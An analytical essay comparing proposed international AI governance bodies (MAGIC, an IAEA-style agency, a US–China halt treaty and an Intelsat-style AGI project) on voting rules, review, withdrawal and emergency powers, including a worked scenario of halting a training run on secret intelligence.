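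The laboratory, possibly in Singapore, would be among the most secure places on Earth. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, each researcher would know only part of the work, and anyone who disclosed secrets could go to prison. Researchers who left could not do similar work elsewhere. These rules would help keep out thieves, but they would also help a corrupt director. If the director were training the model to obey her, a scientist who discovered this might not see enough of the project to prove it, and could face prison for trying to prove it.

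Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific leadership, and note that this would make security harder. They also suggest letting many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most sensitive research. Their proposal has no voting rule, review, exit procedure or emergency procedure. Another paper on the plan, *Taking control* (2023), promises "democratic oversight" of MAGIC, but that requires people with votes, and the original proposal doesn't give anyone a vote.

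#### Votes in Intelsat

Intelsat shows what a more complete set of rules could look like. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites, and it was a working international monopoly for more than a decade. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members invested and voted in proportion to their use of the system. Early estimates of use were based on international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes. Its share fell as others joined but could not go below 50.5 per cent.

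Fourteen kinds of important decision in Intelsat also needed another 12.5 per cent of the vote on top of the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. For a few subjects, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Delay therefore made it easier for the largest member to go ahead, whereas under Ackerman's scheme it makes it easier to stop something. The largest member still needed some allies, however, and most decisions were unanimous.

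These rules were interim, and the Europeans accepted them partly because the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones. From 1973 the permanent rules capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. All sides had expected the American lead in technology to shrink. Forethought recognises that the lead in AI might grow instead, which would make the United States less willing to make the same promise. Its partners would also have less leverage when the permanent rules were negotiated.

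#### Counting to two-thirds

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a later Forethought note, applies the model to AI and includes a draft treaty with nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need its approval to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the draft halt treaty, so many fewer developers would need permission.

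The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing, meaning those that had not trained large models without permission or attacked members, would share 10 per cent. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to ownership, but companies could own shares but not vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds.

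A major decision needs two-thirds of the total shares, but the draft leaves unclear whether that total includes shares that nobody can vote. If all shares count, the United States, with 52 per cent, needs almost 15 percentage points from others. But the last 23 per cent is unsold at the start, and later it could all belong to companies that cannot vote. If those shares don't count, the American share becomes 52/77, or 67.5 per cent, which is just over two-thirds, and the United States could make major decisions alone.

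Forethought's summary of the proposal guards against this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, six of the nine. All the founders' leaders would also have access to switches that turn off the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The project would encrypt the trained models and split them among the founders, so that using them would require six founders to agree. The draft treaty at the end of the note includes none of these three safeguards. This may be an oversight, since Forethought presents the note as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The omission matters because these are the strongest checks in the proposal and states are bound by the text they sign.

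The draft calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. It does not specify what happens if the members miss the deadline.

### A charter that does not exist yet

The campaigner Rufo Guerreschi wants a constituent assembly to create a federal body for AI. Such an assembly would decide for itself who votes, who reviews decisions and how a member leaves, so whoever sets the assembly's voting rules has a large influence on all the other rules.

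An assembly that can decide by majority avoids the main weakness of treaty conferences, where one reluctant government can hold up the rest. The American convention of 1787 went so far as to bypass an existing unanimity rule. Congress had asked the delegates only to revise the Articles of Confederation, which could be amended only if all 13 states agreed. They instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had ratified it. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, ratifying shortly after the US Senate voted to cut off its trade.

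An AI assembly could use the same method to bring in a small country that depended on the others. The method would have little effect on the United States or China, and a federation without either would govern very little frontier AI.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization has a founding agreement, but a search for its voting rules found none, so the comparison below omits it.

### Five designs compared

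The second column gives the IAEA's rules, because Belfield's agency takes the IAEA as its model. "Blank" means that the proposal gives no answer.

| | Certified regulators | IAEA model | Draft halt treaty | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may it do? | Certify countries, and monitor firms if their government asks | Inspect sites and report breaches | Ban or pause training and restrict research | Build advanced AI while others may not | Build AGI and approve members' largest training runs |
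| Who votes? | Open, with several options | 35 states, mostly by majority | The United States and China, by consensus | Blank | Countries, in proportion to ownership |
| Who holds the chips and models? | Firms, under national regulators | Owners keep their plants and material | Owners, at monitored sites; the body can demand copies of models | One secure laboratory | The project, with half its computing in the United States |
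| Who reviews decisions? | No appeal in the governance plan | The Board; the International Court of Justice for disputes about the statute | The United States or China, by veto; there is also a dispute process | Blank | Blank |
| What happens when a member leaves? | It loses access to markets | It gives written notice, and inspections can continue under a separate agreement | It loses access to AI chips | Blank | Blank |
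| How does emergency action end? | National law decides | The body cannot order a halt | New limits lapse after 30 days without Council approval; pauses have no end date | Blank | Blank |

The missing details are in the two proposals for joint laboratories, which would own the most powerful AI. It may have been reasonable to settle whether a joint laboratory was a good idea before drafting its rules. But a government asked to give up its own AI programme for one of these laboratories would be taking a larger risk than under the other proposals, with less information.

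### A halt on secret evidence

Suppose a company in state B is training a large model. An intelligence service gives the director of the AI body secret evidence that the model can help people build weapons and that the company is hiding this. The director wants to stop the training run tonight. B replies that the evidence comes from its rival, state A, whose companies would benefit from the delay. Either B or the director could be right.

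#### With an agency like the IAEA

The director cannot order the halt. She can send inspectors if B lets them in, and she can take the matter to the Board.

According to Trager and colleagues, the IAEA began to consider secret information from national intelligence services after the 1991 Gulf War revealed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq. Only a few staff may see this information, and they sign nondisclosure agreements. Governments can also brief the Director General in private. The agency kept its own ability to check the information it received.

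That ability mattered in March 2003, when the IAEA reported that letters supposedly showing that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger were forged. The agency could well expose false evidence against B in the same way, and B could then win a majority on the Board. But the director's report might not restrain A, just as the IAEA's finding did not stop the United States and its allies from invading Iraq less than two weeks later.

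Genuine evidence more easily fails to lead to action. In February 1993 the IAEA showed its Board American satellite photographs of two suspicious sites in North Korea. The Board asked for access, North Korea refused, and the next month it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later suspended that decision, but inspectors never got the access they had requested. If B refuses too, the Board can go to the Security Council, where B or an ally may have a veto. In the Iran case, more than three years passed between the inspectors' findings and the first sanctions. Belfield notes that the most capable models take months to train, so B's company could finish long before anyone acted, even if every government behaved well.

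#### Under the draft halt treaty

Here the director can have the technical body pause the run immediately. What happens next depends on who B is.

If B is the United States or China, it can veto the pause the same evening, whether the accusation against it is true or false. Scher and colleagues expect each superpower to gather its own intelligence and do much of the enforcing, so the other could still respond with sanctions or more forceful measures of its own, but the body would then no longer be settling the dispute.

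Suppose A is the United States and B is France, which has no veto. China can cancel the pause if it suspects an American trick, and the two governments distrust each other enough to examine such evidence closely. But China may leave the pause in place if it does not care, or if its own companies also want the French model delayed. That commercial motive would be weaker than it is today because the treaty bars companies in every country from training very large models, but medium-sized models can still be valuable.

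France could turn to the treaty's dispute process, but the pause has no end date and would continue in the meantime. Applying the 30-day rule to pauses as well as to general limits would strengthen France's position, because A would then need China's active approval to keep the company idle beyond 30 days. A justified pause might lapse too soon under that rule, but the technical body would have had a month to test the model.

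#### In an Intelsat for AGI

The draft treaty gives no director the power to order a halt, so a director would have to ask the member states. Suppose B is a member state and had permission for the run. Withdrawing that permission seems to be an ordinary decision, which the United States can take alone. But "enforcement" of the project's agreements is listed as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the vote. The withdrawal could count as either, and the draft doesn't say who decides which it is.

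If the halt is an ordinary decision and B's rival is the United States, the United States can stop the run on forged evidence without convincing anyone else. If B is the United States, nobody can pass the order. If the halt is a major decision, it needs the consent of six founders, so the accuser would have to persuade at least five other governments to accept the evidence. But four founders could then block a justified halt, perhaps because they bought their weapons from B.

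If the dangerous model instead belonged to the project itself and was running in an American data centre, the other founders could use the switches to turn it off even if the United States objected. Of the three designs, only this one gives weaker members a direct way to stop the strongest, though American engineers at the site might be able to disconnect the switches first.

Forethought does not specify how many founders must agree to use a switch or to restart the data centres. Suppose each of the eight other founders independently has a 2 per cent chance each year of trying to shut the project down for a bad reason. If any one of them can act alone, the chance of at least one unjustified shutdown in a year is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 per cent. If two must agree, it falls to about 1 per cent. Forged evidence could deceive several allies at once, so 1 per cent is probably too low, but requiring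 a second founder would still prevent most accidents and bluffs.

In each of these designs, those who can cancel or block the order are mostly governments with something to gain or lose. Any of the designs could include a reviewer with access to secret evidence, like the UN's Ombudsperson. The pause could start at once and continue only if the reviewer found the evidence good enough. Both the intelligence services and B would have to trust the reviewer.

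### What the authors reply

Trager and colleagues want the board's structure to prevent states from using the organisation for political ends outside its mandate. The limits on what the organisation holds are a better protection than the board's structure. It would have no chips or models, and national regulators would keep most companies' secrets from it. A corrupt director could therefore not use a laboratory to stay in office, though she could still deny a certificate unfairly.

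Hausenloy and colleagues argue that MAGIC would improve on the current situation, in which a few companies make the decisions behind closed doors while poorer countries may suffer much of the harm. MAGIC would give those countries some influence. This argument addresses representation, but not how the members could remove a director who controlled the only advanced AI.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse central control of chips, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers. They think the present course is much more dangerous, because a private company may build superintelligence controlled by just one to ten people. Their treaty would prevent anyone from having that power while the world worked out how to govern it. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and they suggest limiting new powers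 through narrow mandates, transparency and multilateral controls.

If superintelligence is near, the comparison with the present course is a strong argument for a halt, but a weaker one for letting two governments run it. Speed is a reason to keep the Council small, but a Council of five or seven could also act quickly, and it would give other states some protection when the United States and China agreed. The restrictions could also last for decades. They have no set end date, and loosening them takes the consent of both Council members, so either could keep them in place after the danger had passed.

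One of Forethought's main worries about an international project is that it could concentrate power. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a single country because each partner will fear the others and insist on checks. It also argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to want this than one leader picked at random.

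The first point is reasonable, but the second doesn't fit the voting rule. The median of the nine leaders decides only when they have roughly equal votes. Because the United States holds 52 per cent of the votes, its president alone decides every ordinary question. The founders' separate two-thirds rule would restore something like equality for major decisions, which makes its absence from the draft treaty more serious.

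Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join at all, and concedes that the membership is unjust to most of the world's people. It suggests that the other democracies first form a coalition and bargain together. They would have bargaining power because the Netherlands makes the machines that produce advanced chips and several of the others supply essential parts of the industry. That power would be greatest before they agreed to join, because afterwards the United States would have the votes to decide most of what the project did with their chips.
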